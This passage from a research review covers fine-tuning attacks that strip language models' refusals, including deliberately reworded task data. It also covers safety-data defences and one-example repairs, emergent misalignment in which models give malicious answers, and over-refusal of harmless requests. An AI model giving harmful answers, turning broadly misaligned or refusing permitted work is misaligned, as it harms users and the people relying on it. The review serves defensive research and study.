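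*Do as I Do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) considers customers who might deliberately reword harmless task data so that training on it makes a model more obedient, without including anything a content filter would catch. Its method, Paraphrase, uses another language model to rewrite each safety example in the format and style of the customer's data.

On PIQA, a set of 16,113 questions about everyday physical tasks, adding 1% of rewritten safety examples (about 160) usually brought Llama 2-Chat's attack success rate below 5%. With ordinary safety examples and the most damaging wording, the rate stayed above 40% even at a 50% safety share. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, one kind of rewording raised the rate to 56.0%. Adding 10% of ordinary safety examples lowered it to 23.9%, and the same share of rewritten ones lowered it to zero.

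These large gains apply to data that someone has reworded to cause harm. When Eiras and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on the same tasks in their usual format, it became no more harmful, and they concluded that honest customers were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because they tested the model with AdvBench and a list of harmful questions, and AdvBench had missed most of the damage in the maths experiment by Lyu and colleagues. Eiras and colleagues also trained for one epoch, while Lyu and colleagues trained for six.

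### Which safety examples to choose

The safety set that Bianchi and colleagues released contains refusals of harmful requests, safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests. Pham and colleagues tested 50 examples of each type and found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

They then chose only such refusals, spread evenly over categories of harm (last column of their results above). By linear interpolation, 150 chosen examples did about as well as 200 random ones, but by 1,000 examples the advantage of choosing them was less than a percentage point.

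(The paper's abstract advertises a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% additional data. The reported scores give that reduction with 100 examples, chosen by another of its methods. That is 0.5% of 20,000, so the printed percentage seems to be too small by a factor of ten.)

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *DataRx* that the choice of safety examples mattered far more. They reasoned that a safety example teaches a model little if the model would have refused anyway, which also follows from the training loss. To test this, they split harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered gave lower attack success rates on all three models they tried.

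Their selection method, DataRx, replaces this yes-or-no division with a score. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. DataRx first records the states for 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful requests, and averages each group. If d is a request with its answer, its refusal score at layer l is

$$s^l(d)=\cos\big(h^l(d),C_r^l\big)-\cos\big(h^l(d),C_c^l\big),$$

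where h is the state for d, C with subscript r is the average for refusals, C with subscript c is the average for compliant answers, and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Averaging over all layers gives an overall score R. For each candidate, consisting of a request x and a safe reply, the model also writes its own answer to x. The value of the candidate is

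$$R(x,\ \text{safe reply})-R(x,\ \text{model's own answer}).$$

The value is high when the safe reply is a clear refusal and the model's own answer is not. DataRx keeps the candidates with the highest values.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models on seven ordinary tasks, including maths, medical questions, programming and translation. They added one safety example for every hundred task examples, or between 69 and 102 safety examples. They chose these from two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three lists of harmful requests, and includes the method of Pham and colleagues for comparison.

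| Safety data added (1%) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by category | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by category | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

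Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models more harmful than adding no safety data. The researchers blame noisy examples. One of the lowest-ranked candidates they print answers a harmful request instead of refusing it, and the random draw evidently included enough of these supposed safety examples to seriously worsen the models' behavior.

This also explains much of DataRx's improvement on that dataset. DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, as does the method of Pham and colleagues, which more than halved the rate on Llama 3 compared with random selection. Ranking by internal states halved the rate again. On Aegis, where random examples already worked fairly well, the ranking improved on the simpler method by one to three points.

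Selecting the safety examples with the longest replies did very badly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried it because other research had found that long answers make good training data for following instructions. On Llama 3, the examples with the longest replies from Aegis left an attack success rate of 53.7%, compared with 7.5% for random ones. A long reply gives the model more text to imitate, but less of that text may be a refusal.

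### Whether the count or the percentage predicts the outcome

Neither the number of safety examples nor their share of the training data predicts the attack success rate well. In the DataRx experiments, Llama 3's rate ranged from 4.3% to 59.2%, even though supposed safety data always made up 1% of the training data. Adding 1% drawn at random from Aegis lowered the rate by nearly two thirds, whereas adding up to 1,000 examples lowered it by little more than a third in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. The models and judges differ, but a rule such as "add 3%" would not have predicted either result.

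Even among safety examples of equal quality, the effect could depend on their number or on their percentage of the training data. If harmless data keeps weakening refusals as training goes on, the number of safety examples would have to grow in proportion to it, so the percentage should matter. If harmless data doesn't weaken refusals, a fixed number of safety examples should be enough however large the dataset grows. The experiments above don't show which case holds, because they mostly kept the amount of harmless data the same, so the number and the percentage rose together.

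The ratio curves in the DataRx study have the same limitation, but they show that adding more safety data does not always make a model safer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on school maths and varied the proportion of safety data. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced harmful answers, but in some cases a larger amount raised them again. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to the limited range of harms in the selected examples. Adding more BeaverTails data made the models less safe, though less so when DataRx chose the examples.

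The share of refusals needed also depends on how much damage the fine-tuning does. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that raising the learning rate tenfold greatly increased the loss of refusals on most tasks. It also generally improved task accuracy, so an honest customer has a reason to choose the higher rate. Mistral 7B started with weaker refusals than the other two models and lost many of them even at the lower rate.

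Larger models seem to need proportionally less safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe. It was also harder to keep the smaller model from giving harmful answers without making it refuse harmless requests. This too is evidence about teaching refusals, since Meta was doing its own safety training, and it may not apply to preserving them. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns at 7 and 13 billion parameters, but did not work out how the number of safety examples needed changes with model size.

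### Over-refusal as the price of safety data

The more safety examples Bianchi and colleagues added, the more often their models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They measured this with 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a test with questions such as where one can shoot a photo. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the mixture, LLaMA 7B refused more than half of these prompts. The researchers suspected that the model learned to react to alarming words because the training data had too few such requests with helpful answers.

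Over-refusal can keep rising long after additional safety examples stop making a model safer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on different numbers of safety examples, with three kinds of reply: a plain refusal, a refusal with reasons, and the reasons alone. The table shows how often the models complied with harmless XSTest prompts, so higher is better.

| Safety examples | Plain refusal | Refusal with reasons | Reasons alone |
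|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |

Compliance with harmless prompts fell from 48% with 256 plain refusals to 16% with 2,048, while compliance with harmful AdvBench requests fell only from 3% to 1%. The models trained on reasons alone were nearly as safe, complying with 2% to 3% of the AdvBench requests. On a second list of harmful requests, they complied with 6% at 256 examples, compared with 2% for plain refusals, but this gap had almost disappeared by 1,024. The spread of refusals to harmless requests seems to come more from the stock refusal sentence than from the subject of the examples.

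Another remedy is to add the helpful answers that Bianchi and colleagues thought were missing. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired each harmful training prompt with a harmless one that looks like a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals). On an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut refusals of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%, and refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 74–84% to 30–51%. It also made the model a little less safe, raising the success rate of a list of real jailbreaks from 2.1% to 5.1%, or from 3.1% to 7.9%, depending on how the researchers had picked the harmful prompts.

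The balance between refusals and other data also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Portuguese model whose developers increased its refusal examples to 1,539 without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The developers attributed the increase in over-refusal to the smaller share of general data, though the number of refusals had also grown.

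*Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained models to reflect on whether a request is harmful before answering. On Llama 2 7B, raising the proportion of safety examples with such reflections steadily reduced false refusals without making the model less safe. Larger models benefited more, which fits Meta's experience with Llama 3.

Models can also over-refuse without being fine-tuned on a small safety set. Eiras and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat refused 78% of the 50 XSTest prompts they used before they trained it further, and a smaller share after training on any of the mixtures they tried. Filters can also increase false refusals. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta offers for screening requests and answers, reduced harmful answers in English by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals.

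Safety data usually has little effect on task performance. In the DataRx experiments, accuracy on the seven tasks generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. Eiras and colleagues found an exception with one of the reworded formats, where unmatched safety examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on PIQA from 76.1% to 20.9%. With matched examples, accuracy was 68.9%.

### What fine-tuning services disclose

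Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a company whose models are available only through its own service could add safety examples to every customer's fine-tuning job. OpenAI had described a different safeguard for GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time, which was to screen the data that customers uploaded. The screening did not flag any of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted.

Outside researchers can't see whether the company running such a service adds its own training data. Eiras and colleagues didn't know whether OpenAI did, but their reworded task data still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate from zero to as much as 56%, and their own matched safety examples brought it back to zero. If OpenAI was already mixing in safety examples, they were too few or too unlike the customer's data to prevent that increase.

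## Experiments that restore refusals after they have been lost

If a fine-tuned model has stopped refusing, its developer can train it again on safety examples alone. The model should learn quickly from these examples because it now gives the words of a refusal a low probability. In the two main studies of such repairs, between one and fifty safety examples were enough, even when models had lost their refusals through training on as many as 5,000 other examples.

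### Repair with one safety example

Zhang and colleagues damaged three aligned models by training them on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. They then trained each damaged model for ten epochs on a single safety example, which paired a question about how to bypass system security checks with a refusal of two short sentences. The table shows attack success rates on 330 harmful requests before and after the repair.

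| Harmful examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 95.5%, then 0.0% | 98.5%, then 16.4% | 98.8%, then 10.0% |
| 500 | 98.5%, then 0.0% | 99.1%, then 16.4% | 99.1%, then 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.4%, then 0.0% | 100.0%, then 17.0% | 100.0%, then 10.6% |

Training on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 made almost no difference to the outcome. The first 100 had already removed nearly all the refusals, and one safety example was still enough to reverse the compliance after all 1,000. Model size did not seem to matter either. Zhang and colleagues damaged versions of Llama 2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the repair training converged within ten epochs on all of them.

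The method also worked after other kinds of damage. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on harmless database queries had raised its attack success rate to 18.5%, and the repair lowered it to zero without changing the model's score on the task. In one attack, the harmful training data included the repair's own question with a harmful answer, and the rates after repair were almost the same as in the table. The repair was least effective on Mistral after training on harmful answers with misleading endings, leaving a rate of 22.8%, just below the original model's.

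All three models in the table ended up refusing more than they had before the damage. Mistral originally gave harmful answers to 78 of the 330 requests, and after the repair from 100 harmful examples it gave them to 54. The repair had therefore not simply returned the model to its earlier state. It had pushed the model toward refusing, and slightly past where it began. (Llama's zero is also less exact than it looks, since no harmful answers in 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.)

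A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. The repaired models did not refuse everything. Llama 2-Chat, repaired after training on database queries, kept its task score of 99.4, and its scores on MMLU and on MT-bench, a test of open-ended conversation, were within a tenth of a point of the original model's. But Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, where over-refusal often appears first.

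One of the printed answers suggests that the repaired model picked up some of the wording of its one safety example along with the habit of refusing. Asked about explosives, the original Llama 3.1 had refused and explained that they are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model refused in two short sentences, the second of which was "Please follow safety guidelines", almost exactly how the reply in the safety example ends. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that training on a fixed refusal resembles teaching a model one output for every input, and raises the possibility that such refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite. The repaired model did more than repeat a fixed sentence, however, since its refusal mentioned what the user had asked for, and it could still solve maths problems.

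### How the researchers chose the example

The repair trained on one example, but finding that example took more safety data. Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had the original Llama 2-Chat write a refusal for each. They then searched for the candidate that would do the most good and the least damage. If θ₀ is the original aligned model, θ* the damaged one and θ(w) the damaged model after training on the selected example w, the search looks for the w that minimises

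$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(w)}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

together with a small technical penalty. Here π gives a model's probabilities for its possible answers to a request x, and KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The term for harmful requests is small when the repaired model answers them as the original model would. The term for task data is small when the repaired model still does its new job as the fine-tuned model did.

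The method therefore requires the candidates, the original model, and a set of harmful and task requests for comparing the models. Someone with only a damaged model and a single refusal could not do this search.

The search can't have added much knowledge about what to refuse, though. Choosing one item out of 256 conveys at most

$$\log_2 256 = 8\ \text{bits}$$

of information, far too little to describe which requests are harmful. The repaired models refused requests about fraud, malware and violence after training on one question about security checks, so most of that knowledge must have been in the models already. Zhang and colleagues also used the same example for all the main repairs. Once someone has found a good one, others can reuse it without repeating the search.

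To see how much the choice of example matters, they repaired Llama 2-Chat separately with one example from each of the 11 categories. Training on 100 harmful examples had raised the model's attack success rate to 95.2%. An example about illegal activity lowered it to 0.6%, one about privacy to 1.2% and one about fraud to 3.0%. Examples about hate speech and economic harm each lowered it to 12.4%, one about financial advice to 15.2% and one about malware to 16.4%. The average over the 11 categories was 7.4%. Three general requests lowered the rate most, to between 0.0% and 0.3%. One was the security question, and the other two asked about causing damage or doing something harmful without saying what.

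Even the worst of these examples undid more than four fifths of the damage, so careful selection was needed only to make the repair complete on this test. However, the classifier's rate may overstate how well the weaker examples worked. After the repair with the malware example, GPT-4 gave the model's answers an average harmfulness score of 2.61 out of 5, whereas the best examples brought the average to 1.00, the lowest possible.

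The wording of the reply seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues tried replies written by several other models, and the two Llama models ended with rates of at most 0.9%. They also searched 10,000 examples sampled from public safety datasets. The best one from Anthropic's dataset has a vague request for "something bad" and a reply saying that the assistant doesn't understand the question. Although this is barely a refusal, it brought both Llama models to 0.0%. It worked less well on Mistral and Qwen, where it left the highest rates of the seven examples compared.

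### The cost of using more examples

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on database queries mixed with 100 harmful examples, then repaired them with increasing numbers of safety examples. A single safety example brought the attack success rate back to its original level. Further examples lowered it very little, while accuracy on the database task dropped noticeably. They concluded that one example was the best number to use.

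This differs from protection, where safety examples usually reduce task accuracy only slightly. When a developer mixes safety examples into the task data, the model keeps training on the task throughout. A repair run contains only refusals, so nothing in it maintains the new skill, and a longer run gives the model more time to lose it. Repair studies use very few examples partly because the researchers were trying to change the model as little as possible.

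The repair of GPT-4.1 used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer. After the model had been trained on 100 harmful examples, those ten lowered its attack success rate from 96.4% to 0.0%. In a separate run, where the model had been trained only on database queries, they lowered the rate from 12.4% to 0.0%, and the task score fell just from 100.0 to 99.8. The best-known removal of refusals, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, also used ten examples, but the service's minimum prevents either count from being lower.

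### Repair after harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues studied models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and made two versions of each, one given further safety training on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. All four versions had an attack success rate of 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset raised that rate to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

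Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca instructions, 50 were enough. The fine-tuning that caused the damage took 25 gradient steps with 100 instructions and 1,250 with 5,000. Repair takes fewer steps, at a fifth of the learning rate. With the recovery settings that Guo and colleagues give, it takes 10 steps with ten safety examples and 35 with 50.

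| Damage | Gradient steps | Repair | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 benign examples | 25 | 10 safety examples | 10 |
| 5,000 benign examples | 1,250 | 50 safety examples | 35 |

By this count, restoring refusals took far fewer examples than removing them, but the comparison is uneven. Alpaca instructions contain no harmful requests and weaken refusals only as a side effect, so they are an inefficient way to remove them. The safety examples directly train the behaviour that the researchers measured. It would be fairer to compare them with harmful examples, which target refusals just as directly.

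The damage data grew fifty-fold and the repair data only five-fold. But the larger damage dataset had not removed more refusals, so this doesn't mean that heavily damaged models are proportionally easier to repair. For the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, the attack success rate was 85.7% after 100 instructions and 74.8% after 5,000. The larger dataset did cause a greater loss of other abilities, which the repair did little to reverse.

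| Model and extra safety training | MMLU: aligned, damaged, repaired | BoolQ: aligned, damaged, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 256 examples | 66.5, 30.6, 32.7 | 85.5, 64.6, 68.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 examples | 63.1, 27.6, 28.1 | 84.7, 66.5, 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 256 examples | 74.0, 49.3, 53.6 | 85.4, 80.2, 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 examples | 73.7, 48.5, 50.7 | 85.6, 78.6, 65.5 |

MMLU offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%. The Llama models were not far above that when fifty safety examples restored their refusals, and they stayed there afterwards, so refusing evidently came back far more easily than broad knowledge. The repair also lowered scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by more than ten points in both models given 10,000 extra safety examples. The losses were negligible when the earlier fine-tuning had used LoRA, a method that leaves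 the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the repaired models may have become too cautious in ways these tests would not detect.

### A refusal opening without any training

Guo and colleagues also recovered some refusals without changing the weights. They started every answer from the damaged Llama models with a fixed opening, such as "I'm sorry", and let the model write the rest. In models damaged by training on 100 Alpaca instructions, this lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the model with 10,000.

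The opening "I'm sorry" gives the model no information about which requests are harmful, so Guo and colleagues take its effect as a sign that fine-tuning on harmless data left the model's knowledge of harm in place and disturbed only the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They also took measurements inside the network that bear on this idea. The behavioural test alone is weaker evidence, because a model that has already written "I'm sorry" will tend to continue with a refusal whatever the request was. Trying the opening on harmless requests would have helped to distinguish these explanations, because a damaged model that wrote "I'm sorry" and then answered them anyway would still be telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

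Even so, with only the opening to help, the model with more safety training refused nearly every request, while the other still complied with about a third. Heavier safety training seems to have left more behind in the model. A complete repair can hide such a difference, as it did when ten safety examples repaired both models.

### Repairing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause damage that has little to do with refusals. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being trained to write code with hidden security flaws, also gave malicious answers to everyday questions. Such broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found little sign of it on StrongReject, a standard list of harmful requests. It mostly changes how a model answers harmless questions, so repairing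 it shows how fast a model can return to good behaviour, but not how many training examples it takes to restore refusals.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) started with a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to 44 questions. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples), 0.1% of answers were still misaligned with secure code, a single ambiguous case, and 0.5% with health advice.

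The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many examples this repair took. The main text gives 120, although 35 batches of four make 140. A summary table lists 200, and the abstract gives "a few hundred". All of these are far fewer than the 6,000 examples that had caused the damage.

The repair data consisted of benign examples (ordinary good answers), not safety examples. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, benign examples caused the damage. Whether such data helps or harms evidently depends on what the model has learned and which behaviour researchers measure. Examples of good code and health advice counter a general habit of giving bad answers, but they don't show a model how to refuse.

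The repair reduced every kind of misbehaviour on a wider set of tests, but some had not fully returned to normal within 180 steps, or 720 examples. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading, while good data from the same subject does more to undo what the model learned from the bad data. They warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and does not imply that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misbehaviour.

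In another experiment, they mixed correct and incorrect answers in one dataset of 6,000 examples. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure, and the effect was mild even then, so a minority of secure code was enough to prevent most of the damage. They caution that 25% is not a safe limit, since other researchers have corrupted models with much smaller shares of bad data.

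### How well the quick re-alignment holds up

Later experiments support the idea that good data reverses emergent misalignment, but cast doubt on how quickly and completely it does so. *Conditional misalignment* repeated the experiment, training on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. More conversations meant less misalignment. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so an evaluation that stopped there would have passed it as repaired. But when the standing instruction asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% were still misaligned. Nearly all of these came from two of the eight questions, and the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

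Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice and then on safe answers to the same questions. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to reverse most of the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared, so much of the apparent speed had come from the difference in length.

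Their main experiment used one model and one kind of advice, so it does not overturn the OpenAI result. But if OpenAI's good examples also differed from the insecure code in length or style, that difference could explain part of the speed of its repair. This is plausible for the health advice, since prose and code have little in common. The doubt applies less to experiments that restored refusals. Those researchers wanted the model to give a short refusal instead of a long harmful answer, so the difference in length is part of the behaviour they were trying to restore.

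Secure code may not repair every model equally well, because training on it made some undamaged models less aligned. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four undamaged models on either insecure or secure code and scored how well aligned their answers were, from 0 to 100. Insecure code lowered all four models' scores, including from 93.2 to 67.7 for GPT-4o and from 93.3 to 41.9 for GPT-4.1. Secure code left both GPT models' scores about the same but lowered one large Qwen model's score from 93.1 to 82.1 and another's from 88.8 to 83.5.

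As with refusals, good behaviour can be restored without training examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made four open models misaligned by training them on harmful advice. They then adjusted the models' internal states while the models were answering, without further training. The best adjustments reduced misaligned answers from between 17% and 35% to about 1%. In such cases, the number of examples needed for a repair is the number needed to make a small change that someone could also make directly.

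### Models with no earlier safety training

Every model in these repair experiments had safety training before it lost its refusals, so the experiments can't separate two explanations for why so few examples restored them. Safety training may leave something in the weights that a few examples can reactivate, or refusing may be quick to learn even for a model that has never refused before.

Applying the same repair to a model that had never learned to refuse would help decide between them. If one safety example also taught that model to refuse a wide range of harmful requests while answering harmless ones, earlier alignment would not be needed to explain the result. Existing experiments only partly test this. The models in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* learned to refuse within a few steps, but soon refused most harmless requests as well. This suggests that models learn to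 refuse quickly but take longer to learn to refuse selectively. A model that could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would already have part of what it needs to refuse selectively.

OpenAI's "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no training to refuse harmful requests, would have suited such a test, but Wang and colleagues used the ordinary GPT-4o for their re-alignment experiment. They did find that training on bad advice made the helpful-only version about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so emergent misalignment does not require prior safety training.

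Zhang and colleagues repaired their models with one carefully chosen example, but the smallest harmful set they used to damage a model had ten. They did not search for the single harmful example that would remove the most refusals, so their result shows that one example can be enough to restore refusals, but not that restoring them takes fewer examples than removing them.

### Going back to the old weights

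A company that has kept a copy of the original model can also restore its refusals without any safety examples by loading the old weights, but it loses whatever the model learned from the fine-tuning. When the training data was entirely harmful, the model learned nothing worth keeping, so loading the old weights is the better choice. Experiments that fine-tune only on harmful data are useful for studying how refusals return, but a company in that situation wouldn't need training to restore them.

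Repair is useful when fine-tuning has also taught the model something valuable. Fine-tuning on database queries raised Llama 2-Chat's score on that task from 14.9 to 99.4, but also raised its attack success rate from 0.0% to 15.4%. The one-example repair removed the harmful answers and kept the score. It took little more than a minute of computing time, less than repeating the fine-tuning under better protection would take.

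The four models that Guo and colleagues repaired had lost between 25 and 36 points on MMLU after full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca instructions, and they also did worse on the other general tests. By those measures, going back to the models from before fine-tuning would have been better than any repair.

The selection method of Zhang and colleagues also needs the original model, so anyone able to run the search could instead go back to using that model. A person who has only the damaged model cannot do either, but could still train it on the published example. None of this helps against someone who deliberately removes refusals from a downloaded model, since that person does not want to restore them.

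*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 open models. Those models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave, and stopping the training early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. A developer who saves copies of the model during fine-tuning could therefore return to one from before the misalignment appeared, which would take much less work than starting again.

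Another approach goes back for some of the weights and keeps the rest. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, first construct an exaggerated version of the aligned model. If W₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning and Wₐ the model after further alignment, the exaggerated version is

$$W_e=(1+\beta)\,W_a-\beta\,W_0,$$

which continues in the direction that the alignment training had moved the weights, by an amount β. The method then identifies the weights that contribute most to safe answers. It compares them with the same weights in the fine-tuned model, layer by layer, and copies the exaggerated values into the layers that have changed the most.

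Yi and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 50 of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. When the task was classifying sentences as positive or negative, the method lowered the share of harmful answers from 56.6% to 20.4%, and task accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.2%. When the task was school maths, the share fell from 53.2% to 15.4% and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%. The one-example repair did better in its own tests, but those used different models and a different judge. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes another way to edit weights after fine-tuning, compares its method with others, including the one-example repair, on Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3.5 9B.

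How well copying weights back worked depended on how the model had first learned to be safe. For four kinds of alignment training that use comparisons between better and worse answers, the method lowered the share of harmful answers to between 17.0% and 31.9%. When the model had only learned to imitate safe answers, the method lowered the share from 53.3% to 46.6%. Yi and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to weaker safety abilities in the weights that the method copies.

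## Tests of how long added or restored refusals last

A developer may fine-tune a repaired model again, and so can anyone who downloads it. If the refusals disappear in that next round, restoring them with one or ten examples achieves less than it seems to. The same concern applies when someone trains an undamaged model on extra safety examples as a precaution. Researchers have measured the durability of added refusals, meaning how well they survive later fine-tuning, much more than that of restored ones.

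### Harmless fine-tuning after extra safety training

Guo and colleagues trained their Llama and Qwen models on 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples, which paired harmful requests from a public safety dataset with refusals written by GPT-4o. They then tried to weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the models on harmless Alpaca instructions for five epochs, either in full or with LoRA. For comparison, they fine-tuned the developers' own releases in the same way. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over two runs.

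| Model and extra safety examples | Before | Full, 100 benign | Full, 5,000 benign | LoRA, 100 benign | LoRA, 5,000 benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 | 0.0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 | 0.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 | 0.0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
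| Qwen2.5, 10,000 | 0.0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 instructions removed most of the refusals in all six models. The Llama model with 10,000 extra examples ended 16 points below Meta's release, but the one with 256 ended 10 points above it. Both scored 0% before the fine-tuning, so those scores did not predict the difference.

A small amount of extra safety training seems to have made refusals less durable. In seven of the eight comparisons in the table, the model trained on 256 extra examples ended up less safe than the developer's released model, which had no extra examples. Training on ten thousand examples nearly always worked better than training on 256, but the result was safer than the released model in only five comparisons, and in one of those by only 0.3 points. The extra training was also fine-tuning, so it may have disturbed some of the developer's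 more varied safety training while teaching a narrow habit of refusing. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The advantage of the 10,000 examples also depended on which harmless instructions the models were trained on afterwards. Guo and colleagues used two published ranking methods to pick 100 Alpaca instructions that should conflict least with Llama's refusals. With the first method, the attack success rate was 52.7% for Meta's release, 54.2% with 256 extra examples and 54.5% with 10,000. With the second, the rates were 66.7%, 61.8% and 70.6%. On 100 random instructions from Dolly, another public dataset, the models with 10,000 extra examples did better than the releases by only two points for Llama and six for Qwen.

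Refusals added with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did not last either. The researchers aligned a Llama model this way, and its attack success rate rose from zero to 67.0% after training on 100 Alpaca instructions. After 5,000, it was 67.9%.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an even larger gap between a developer's safety training and a later addition. The researchers made models safer using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, and then used LoRA to train the models on 400 harmless conversations. All four probe-trained models lost their safety. On a 0-to-1 harmfulness scale, one went from 0.09 to 0.83 and another from 0.08 to 0.91, while Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. The test had only 40 requests, but differences this large are unlikely to be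 due to chance.

### Whether 100 ordinary examples cancel 10,000 safety examples

The 59.6% in the table invites the conclusion that 100 ordinary examples can cancel 10,000 safety examples. But the fine-tuning that produced it was aggressive. It changed all the model's weights, at two and a half times the learning rate of the extra safety training. In the same run, the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 63.1 to 47.2. Since guessing would score about 25, the model lost

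$$\frac{63.1-47.2}{63.1-25}\approx 42\%$$

of its score above chance. By the same logic, 100 instructions cancelled two fifths of the measured knowledge that the model had gained from its entire pretraining. Few people would accept that as an exchange rate between the two kinds of data, and the exchange rate for safety examples is no more meaningful.

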